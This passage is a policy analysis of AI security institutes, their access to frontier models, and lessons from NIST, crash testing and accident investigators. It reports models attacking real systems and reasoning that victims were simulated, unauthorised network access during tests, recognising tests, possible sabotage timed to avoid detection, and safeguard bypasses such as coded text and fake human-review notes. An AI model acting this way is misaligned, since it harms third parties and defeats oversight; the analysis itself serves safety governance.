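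Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. It offered the model only to approved American organisations and did not give it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that Anthropic had never bypassed AISI before. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after rating its cybersecurity capability "critical", and AISI tested it that week. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

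On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to that week's launches.

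*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays two reasons that a senior American official gave Politico. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and it expected to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason has some force, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired them. But giving a model to a few government testers in an allied country carries much less risk than putting it on sale.

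If a developer withheld a model until release, AISI could then use it as any customer can. But the institute would have lost the chance to warn the developer before release, and possibly access to the version with its filters disabled.

The reports disagree about how firm the request was. Stan describes it as a request and says Anthropic appeared to have gone along with it. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls it an order and says it prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

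The difference between a request and an instruction may not have mattered much to the companies, since three months earlier the same government had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

Access returned on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, when the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, and says it covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports only that developers could now share models with AISI without getting into trouble with the administration, and that they did not have to.

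The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer. If the White House was responsible for the omission of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted about 40 days.

Like AISI, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait. It got access to the earlier Mythos 5 after a three-month delay, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. Both Anthropic and the US government had previously restricted that model.

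The dispute shows that AISI can lose access because of a decision made in another country, even with expertise, a good reputation and a record of working with both companies. After losing access, the institute needed a minister to negotiate with that country's government.

### What developers changed after a test

The clearest accounts of changed conduct come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both described their work with the institutes in September 2025.

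| Tester | What the testers found | What the developer says it did |
|---|---|---|
| US institute | Two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites | Fixed both within one business day |
| AISI | Weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, described in more than a dozen reports | Made some engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters |
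| Both institutes | Ways past Anthropic's filters, including coded text and false notes claiming that a person had already reviewed the request | Fixed the weaknesses and restructured part of its safeguards |

The ChatGPT Agent case is the best evidence that an institute can add something to a company's own checks. OpenAI's other protections seemed at first to make the two flaws useless to an attacker, but the US institute's staff combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI might have found this attack later, but possibly not before an attacker did.

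These changes fit the theory of expert authority, which predicts that companies will take advice when it costs little to follow or reveals a fault they want to fix. No developer wants criminals to take over its customers' accounts. The NTSB's "safety actions", the improvements that operators make before it issues any recommendation, are similar. A finding that called for something expensive, such as postponing a profitable model by three months, would better test an institute's influence, but none of these three cases involved one.

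The developers are also describing their own conduct and have an interest in appearing responsive. Outsiders cannot check how well the repairs worked, but AISI can by testing again, which is a good reason for it to publish results over time.

Some of AISI's results suggest improvement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a "universal jailbreak" for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about biology. But the experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested.

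It is hard to say how much of this improvement AISI caused, because Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 under their own safety policies. To separate the two influences, a researcher would need to compare developers that received AISI's detailed findings with similar developers that did not, but there are probably too few frontier developers for a convincing comparison.

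The July 2026 incident raises the same difficulty. Some of the worst behaviour came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which submitted malicious code to a real software project. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic may have trained them differently because of the incident, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the replay may not show how they would behave elsewhere.

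### Inspect, AISI's testing software

AISI has also influenced how others test models. In May 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source software package for building and running evaluations.

A test in Inspect has three main parts. The first is a set of tasks, such as 100 questions or 20 computer systems to break into. The second, the "solver", controls how the model attempts each task, including which tools it can use and how many steps it can take. The third, the "scorer", marks the result. A tester can compare two models by keeping all three parts the same for both.

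Other testers adopted Inspect voluntarily. The US institute used it to adapt AgentDojo, an existing test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Apollo Research and METR, two independent organisations that test frontier models, decided to move their work to Inspect. Outside contributors have added ready-made tests to a shared library.

Inspect is probably AISI's closest equivalent to NIST's measurement work. The work it saves is enough reason for organisations to adopt it, and tests are easier to repeat when several organisations build them in the same way. NIST's face recognition scores were useful to buyers partly because every developer took the same test. Inspect could help someone rank AI models in a similar way, but a developer that uses it can still keep the results private or release the model regardless of the results.

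### Institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and India

The institutes in Asia have concentrated on guidance, shared methods and problems that the British and American testers might otherwise neglect.

Japan put its institute inside an existing public body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In September 2024 the institute published two guides, one on evaluating an AI system's safety and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Japanese officials also worked with NIST on a "crosswalk", a document that matches Japan's guidelines for businesses to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that operates in both countries can use it to avoid running two sets of procedures.

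Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. In 2025 Singapore led other members of the international network in testing models' safeguards in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English. This finding is useful to governments whose citizens mostly speak other languages, because most large developers do their safety work mainly in English.

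South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 within a government-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute, and planned for about 30 staff. It has a firmer legal position than its British and American counterparts. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for a safety institute and places risk-management duties on developers of the largest models. The science ministry enforces the act, so the institute could contribute technical work for a regulator to use, as the NTSB does with the FAA.

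India announced its institute in January 2025 and chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which universities and other research bodies do most of the work under a government programme. Early projects included detecting deepfakes and reducing bias. The design is cheaper than building a central laboratory, but scattered university teams may find it harder to handle a developer's confidential model.

This work is more likely to affect local companies' procedures or a ministry's rules than the release of a frontier model. The Korean institute's influence should be the easiest to trace, because researchers will be able to compare its guidance with what the ministry requires.

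### AI laws that refer to NIST's guidance

Several American states have used NIST's work on AI much as Ohio used the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary and flexible.

Texas has the clearest example. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. The most serious violations can each carry a penalty of up to $200,000, so the defence may be worth having. But "substantially complies" is about as vague as Ohio's wording.

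Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, covered AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework, an international standard or an equivalent. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act before it took effect. NIST's guidance has legal force in a state only while legislators keep the law that refers to it.

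California's SB 53 instead requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they take account of national standards, international standards and accepted industry practice. It names no single standard. Developers must also state publicly how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, even if none were. This gives an institute some of the leverage that Greg Clark wanted in 2024. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general model as SB 53.

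Most of the credit for the Texas and Colorado provisions belongs to NIST rather than to the US institute. NIST finished the main framework ten months before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, and it had long been known for writing standards that companies found acceptable. The provisions are therefore good evidence that legislators will borrow voluntary guidance on AI, but not that they will borrow it from a new body that mainly tests models.

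### The American testing framework and the June 2026 withdrawal

Techzine's *Claude Fable 5 en Mythos 5 geblokkeerd* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for non-Americans, a few days after their release. Anthropic suspended the models for all users, and the government lifted the restrictions at the start of July. The US institute's connection to the order is unclear.

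The order came from the Commerce Department, which has legal power over exports. Jones reports that the department worried that users could bypass the models' guardrails. The US institute is part of the department and tests for this kind of weakness, so its staff may have supplied or checked the evidence. But Jones does not credit them with the finding, which could also have come from a company, another agency or an outside researcher.

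If the institute's tests contributed to the government's order, the case would resemble an NTSB finding that leads the FAA to ground an aircraft. Otherwise, the government halted a frontier model without needing its own specialist testers. These possibilities support very different conclusions about the institute's value, and the government could show which is correct by publishing the technical basis for its order.

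The administration has been similarly secretive about its testing arrangements. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework followed in August, but the administration did not publish it and was still refusing to release information about it in early November. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports that companies badly want to join the "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected companies access to advanced models before the public, but that few people outside the administration understand how it works.

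The government could publish the procedure without publishing the results, which it is sometimes reasonable to keep secret because a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks could itself help attackers. The framework cannot influence industry as NIST's standards did if most companies do not know what it contains. Buyers cannot write it into contracts, and courts cannot use it to judge what a reasonable developer would have done.

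### Who directs the institutes

The US institute has had little stability. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and it had no permanent director in November 2026. Its staff report informally to the White House, which may get their findings to people with power faster but also makes it harder for the institute to publish results the White House dislikes.

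The administration can currently change the institute's name and duties without asking Congress. The House bill to write the institute into law would give it more protection. The Chemical Safety Board's history suggests that a statute helps most when enough members of Congress will also defend the budget each year.

AISI is also part of a government department. Unlike the OTA, it has no board of its own, and its leaders do not serve fixed terms as NTSB members do. Ministers have treated it well so far, but they could cut its budget or change its priorities without new legislation.

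Another difficulty is that AISI recruits from the same small group of specialists as the developers it tests, and some of its staff will reasonably expect to work for those companies later. In a related case outside AISI, the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan in September 2026 about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), concerned his continuing position as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency.

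### AISI's influence on British ministers

AISI has had more visible success in setting the government's agenda than in changing companies' conduct. In a statement to parliament on 7 September, the minister cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The newest models were improving even faster.

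In late November, AISI's directors wrote about the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

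On 30 November Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, told MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that he wants an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. The recent budget had also provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services.

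AISI was one of several influences on Burnham. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and the previous week attackers, probably using AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The letter may have mattered most by helping him interpret these events, as Haas expected experts to do when leaders are uncertain after a shock.

Incidents seem to have prompted more action in parliament than test results did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Onwurah asked in her letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In October the Commons business committee began its inquiry by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic about why they had left over safety. It then questioned four developers, and heard from AISI and senior officials last, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of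 Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

### Proposed powers in Britain

That inquiry led to *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November. The committee wants the government to deal with the lack of powers over access, incident reporting and deployment, as well as developers' unverified safety claims, their internal use of models before release, and the release of open-weight models that nobody can later withdraw. It also recommends better protection for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for harm.

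Giving AISI a right of access would therefore address only part of the committee's concern. If AISI found that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the developer disagreed, somebody would still need the power to stop the release. The committee says the government, which answers to parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. AISI would provide the evidence, much as the OTA did for Congress, but the government could act on it directly.

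Narayan had already promised a tougher approach on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that AISI had regained its access. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with only four inspectors. This is an odd precedent for an institute without regulatory powers, because Parliament let those inspectors enter mills, make rules and punish owners who broke them.

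Four days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to decide how strict its rules should be and which risks they should cover. The government is acting mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and increases the fines for those that neglect their security. Most of the bill concerns essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. The amendment that Smith criticised would apply to AI developers more directly.

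After the committee's report, the government still relied on consent. On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

A British law would also have limits, because most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain, and many developers would probably accept this to keep their British customers. That condition would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not yet offering the model in Britain.

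## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

Several research groups have compared AI with older industries to advise policymakers. Most conclude that voluntary arrangements need legal backing when a failure could be catastrophic. But they mainly studied regulators, so their work gives only indirect evidence about agencies without regulatory powers.

### What the comparative studies found

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from a British research group, looked at how the United Kingdom governs medicines, food, finance, transport, energy and communications. Every regulator it described has statutory powers, and none of these sectors relies on voluntary standards alone. The briefing does not measure whether people are safer under these regulators than under a voluntary scheme, but its staffing figures are a useful guide to scale. In 2022 the aviation regulator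 had about 1,270 staff and the nuclear regulator about 670, while AISI now has somewhat more than 100 technical staff.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, covers the narrower question of how to get AI developers to protect their systems against theft and sabotage. It compares American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It concludes that a scheme needs capable leadership, clear requirements, independent checks and enforcement, and that it works less well if any of these is weak.

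Their electricity case is the most useful here because it covers the years before and after enforcement began. A blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the industry then set up a council to run voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them. After decades without regulatory powers, the council itself decided that it needed them and asked for legal backing. Congress provided it in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

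Mitch and colleagues expect a mandatory scheme to make AI developers the most secure, at the highest cost to industry, and voluntary cooperation to achieve the least. This ranking is a judgement, since they acknowledge that there was too little public data on companies' security to tell which of the older schemes worked best.

*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) is more optimistic about doing without regulation. The report, written for a Georgetown University research centre, came out of 2022 workshops where invited speakers presented cases from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green buildings and medical devices. It recommends voluntary standards, government purchasing and public "naming and shaming". Its best example is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Of the 98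 countries it had listed, 72 had improved enough to be removed. But a listing can also lead other countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures, so embarrassment was not the only pressure.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), another RAND report, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chosen because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Genetic engineering is the strongest case for voluntary restraint. In the 1970s researchers worldwide paused certain experiments until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules in 1975. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but even many of its signatories ignored it. Vermeer thinks the 1970s pause worked because a fairly small group of scientists agreed about the risks.

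Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) suggests asking which functions of an older institution would be useful for AI, rather than which institution is the closest match. Microsoft develops AI and has an interest in how governments answer, but the suggestion is sensible. Crash ratings, for instance, might be a poor model for certifying that an AI system is safe but a good one for comparing two systems.

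### Models that recognise a test

Crash ratings and NIST's face recognition tests are weaker precedents for testing frontier AI because an AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test. A manufacturer can design a car for a particular crash test, but the car's structure is the same in the laboratory as on the road.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, give some idea of how often this might happen. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The figure was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model seemed even more aware of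 tests than Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable public model.

The higher figures matter more than the average. Suppose a model would misbehave in ten of 1,000 real tasks, but never when it suspects a test. Testers should still see about seven of the ten cases if it suspects a test in 29% of runs, but probably one or none if it does so in 95%.

AISI's accident in July 2026 revealed a different problem. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in simulation for AISI to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers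 asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models had similar faults, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such results as important evidence of a fault, even if a developer dismisses them because the model thought nobody would get hurt. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake in deployment.

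Good results are harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A test can still expose a fault, but passing it is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a good crash rating is for a car.

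Testers can partly solve the problem of models recognising tests by making the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the models could reliably tell from real use. UK AISI tested three Anthropic models for sabotage of research and found none, but it warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. The three models were also older than Mythos Preview, and newer ones may be better at spotting a simulation.

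The Volkswagen diesel case suggests another solution. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit and without regulatory powers, exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. The equivalent for AI is monitoring systems in ordinary use after release, which the Institute for Security and Technology also recommends. Developers hold most of the records that an institute would need for this.

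### Models that change within months

NIST took four years to publish the first revision of its Cybersecurity Framework and another six to publish the second. Narayanan and colleagues call even the four-year revision too slow for AI. At the pace AISI has measured, models would be able to reliably complete cyber tasks nearly 800 times as long after four years. The IPCC's cycle of six or seven years is even less suitable. Regulators can be slower still, sometimes taking 10 to 12 years to issue a new US workplace safety standard.

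Small updates to a model cause another problem, much like one seen with medical devices. US regulators approve a device more quickly if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. Narayanan and colleagues describe how many small changes, each harmless by itself, can add up to a device quite unlike the one originally tested. The problem is worse for AI because developers cannot reliably predict what a change in training will do.

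An institute might agree to retest a model only after an update that raises some dangerous ability by more than 10%, as measured by the developer. Ten updates of 5% each would never trigger a test, but together they would raise the ability by 63%. The institute could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version it tested, instead of the last version on sale.

The speed of AI development is a stronger objection to relying on written standards than to relying on tests, because an institute can add a harder task to its tests without years of consultation. Some private bodies can also update written standards quickly. The US Green Building Council, a non-profit, can update its LEED standard for green buildings without going through a regulator, and governments have required LEED for their own buildings.

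Legislators could keep a law up to date by requiring developers to take whatever tests the institute currently uses, but the institute would then in effect be writing binding rules.

### No agreed measure of catastrophic risk

The risk of an AI catastrophe has no agreed measure, whereas researchers could check IIHS's crash ratings against the number of drivers killed, and governments can count emissions in tonnes. Vermeer argued in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed and rigorous than scenarios of nuclear war, and that experts disagreed about how serious the risk was. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar point about the IPCC, whose position rests on a consensus about the dangers of climate change. The incidents of 2026 have made some of AI's dangers more concrete, but they have not produced an agreed measure.

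Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, it says that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment (generally acting against the company's intentions) that the company has not noticed. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in 20 and another one in 10,000. If AISI thought the risk was higher, it would have no accepted scale on which to show that the company was wrong.

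An institute can still measure things that contribute to the risk. NIST compared error rates in face recognition without first settling when the police should use it. AISI can similarly measure how long experts take to get past a model's safeguards, or how often the model completes a cyberattack. Such figures can show that one model is more dangerous than another in a particular respect, but not how likely a disaster is. The decision to stop a release will therefore still depend on judgement.

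### Use inside the company before release

A new car is little danger to the public until people drive it on the road, so a crash test around its launch is early enough. An AI model can do harm before its release, because developers use it for their own work and give it difficult tasks during testing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats a model acting against its developer's intentions as more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's internal use than through outside use. If that is right, much of the danger has already begun by the time a model is tested just before release.

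Smaller incidents have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested.

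Institutes could ask for access earlier, as there are precedents in other industries. Medicines regulators require evidence of safety before a developer moves to the next phase of trials, and nuclear rules protect the people who work at a plant. Anthropic already reviews models before it deploys them internally, so outside testers could join that review.

But the medical and nuclear precedents depend on legal powers. A company also has less reason to admit testers before internal use than before a public release, because it has no launch to publicise and more secrets to protect. California law now requires large developers, under SB 53, to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

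### Evidence and expertise held by a few developers

The IPCC can draw on thousands of published papers, and the OTA could usually find experts outside the industry it was studying, but a few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the British government relied largely on industry for its understanding of AI. AISI has since hired many specialists, which has narrowed the gap with companies in expertise more than in data.

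The companies' records are very large. After the July accident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for its September report, about 12,000 times as many. An institute could not repeat a search that large without the company's data and a great deal of computing power.

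Outside scrutiny may still help a company find problems itself. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the models had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the independent testing organisation.

The NTSB deals with a similar imbalance by writing its analysis without the manufacturers that helped it collect the facts. AISI and Anthropic did something comparable in October by publishing separate analyses of the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. AISI could do this because it had run the test and already had the transcripts. To get the records of an incident inside a developer, AISI would need the company's consent or a subpoena power like the NTSB's.

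### Foreign developers

NIST's SP 800-171 spread because the Pentagon required it in contracts with companies that depended on its business. Most AI institutes belong to governments that have much less to offer the leading developers, nearly all of which are American or Chinese. Britain also learned in September 2026 that a foreign government can interrupt its institute's access.

Purchasing has limits even for the United States. Mitch and colleagues point out that it influences only developers that want federal business, and that strict conditions might deter some of them. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, was so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. If a smaller country set a demanding test, developers might launch there late, or its own ministries might look for a way around the test.

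However, companies do submit to foreign tests when they want customers. The Japanese company NEC entered NIST's face recognition tests voluntarily, and carmakers from several continents design for Euro NCAP. Governments could increase their influence by buying together. A developer might give up a country that provides 2% of its revenue, but it would be more reluctant to give up 15 such countries that all required the same test.

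Narayanan and colleagues propose that the G7 discuss an AI equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force that would list irresponsible companies as well as countries. This would be difficult without American support, because the United States could protect its companies from the consequences of being listed.

### Catastrophes without earlier accidents

Investigators helped make flying safer by learning from many separate crashes, each of which left most of the world unharmed. The worst AI failure might happen without similar but smaller failures before it. An agency modelled on the NTSB to investigate AI failures could then have little to study until the worst one had happened.

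A long period without a catastrophe would not be very reassuring. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% each year, the world would still have about a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one.

Near misses are the best reply to this objection, and several occurred at Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI in 2026. The US nuclear regulator requires operators to report events that could have compromised security, and inspects plants with repeated or serious problems more closely. An investigator of AI incidents could use reports in the same way if developers had to file them.

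But the incidents that people notice may not be typical. If sophisticated models attempt sabotage only when they are likely to succeed, as AISI suspects they might, investigators will mostly see the failures of less capable or less careful models. The number of reported incidents could even fall as models get better at avoiding detection, which would look like progress.

The researchers at Asilomar acted on a risk before it had caused a disaster, so people do not always need an accident to persuade them. It helped that their technical question was narrow and that they agreed on the danger. Without those advantages, an institute has to persuade developers to pay for protection against something that has never happened. The NTSB struggled to persuade railroads to pay for protection even after repeated train crashes.

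### Differences that favour the institutes

**Frontier AI has few companies to check.** The US health privacy law HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had only 60 investigators to enforce it. The Pentagon's certification programme also ran short of assessors. If ten AI developers each released four important models a year, an institute would have 40 models to test, which is realistic for a staff of AISI's size. But if one developer refused, the institute could be unable to test a large share of the most capable models.

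**Developers have their own reasons to want outside tests.** Leading carmakers attacked Euro NCAP when it began, while several AI developers have given AISI special access. A government can offer developers intelligence about foreign hackers and specialist knowledge of weapons that they would struggle to get elsewhere. Mitch and colleagues add that companies find it easier to spend money on security if they trust that their competitors must do the same. These reasons could weaken when a test threatens to delay a profitable launch.

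**Developers can fix some faults quickly.** OpenAI fixed a fault in ChatGPT Agent within a day, whereas American railways took fifty years to install positive train control. A developer can also update its safeguards for all its customers at once. But changing how a model tends to behave is harder than closing a security hole, and a developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded.

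Investigators benefit from working with software too. The NTSB can't crash the same aircraft again, but Järviniemi and colleagues could recreate the Mythos 5 incident and ask the model questions at different points. Testers can also correct their methods quickly. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer standard by October.

### Which lessons survive

Each precedent still applies in part to frontier AI. The differences weaken the idea that an institute could certify a model as safe more than they weaken the case for using an institute to find faults.

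| Precedent | What weakens it for frontier AI | Lesson that survives |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's cybersecurity guidance | Models change faster than standards, and most institutes' governments are not major customers of the developers | Write guidance that laws and contracts can use, keep it current and make compliance possible to check |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Models may recognise a test, and developers can decline to take part | Use hidden tasks and named results to compare models, but do not treat a pass as proof of safety |
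| Crash ratings | Harm can occur before release, and no figure like road deaths exists to validate the scores | Vary the tests so that companies cannot improve only what they expect testers to measure |
| Accident investigators | Companies hold the records, and a catastrophe may come without similar accidents before it | Investigate near misses independently, with a legal right to the evidence |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Much of the expertise and data is inside the companies | Employ specialists who can question the industry's claims, and make them useful to many decision-makers |
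| IPCC | Reports take years, experts disagree about the risk and much of the evidence is private | Agree on common methods of measuring and reporting, even while governments disagree about policy |
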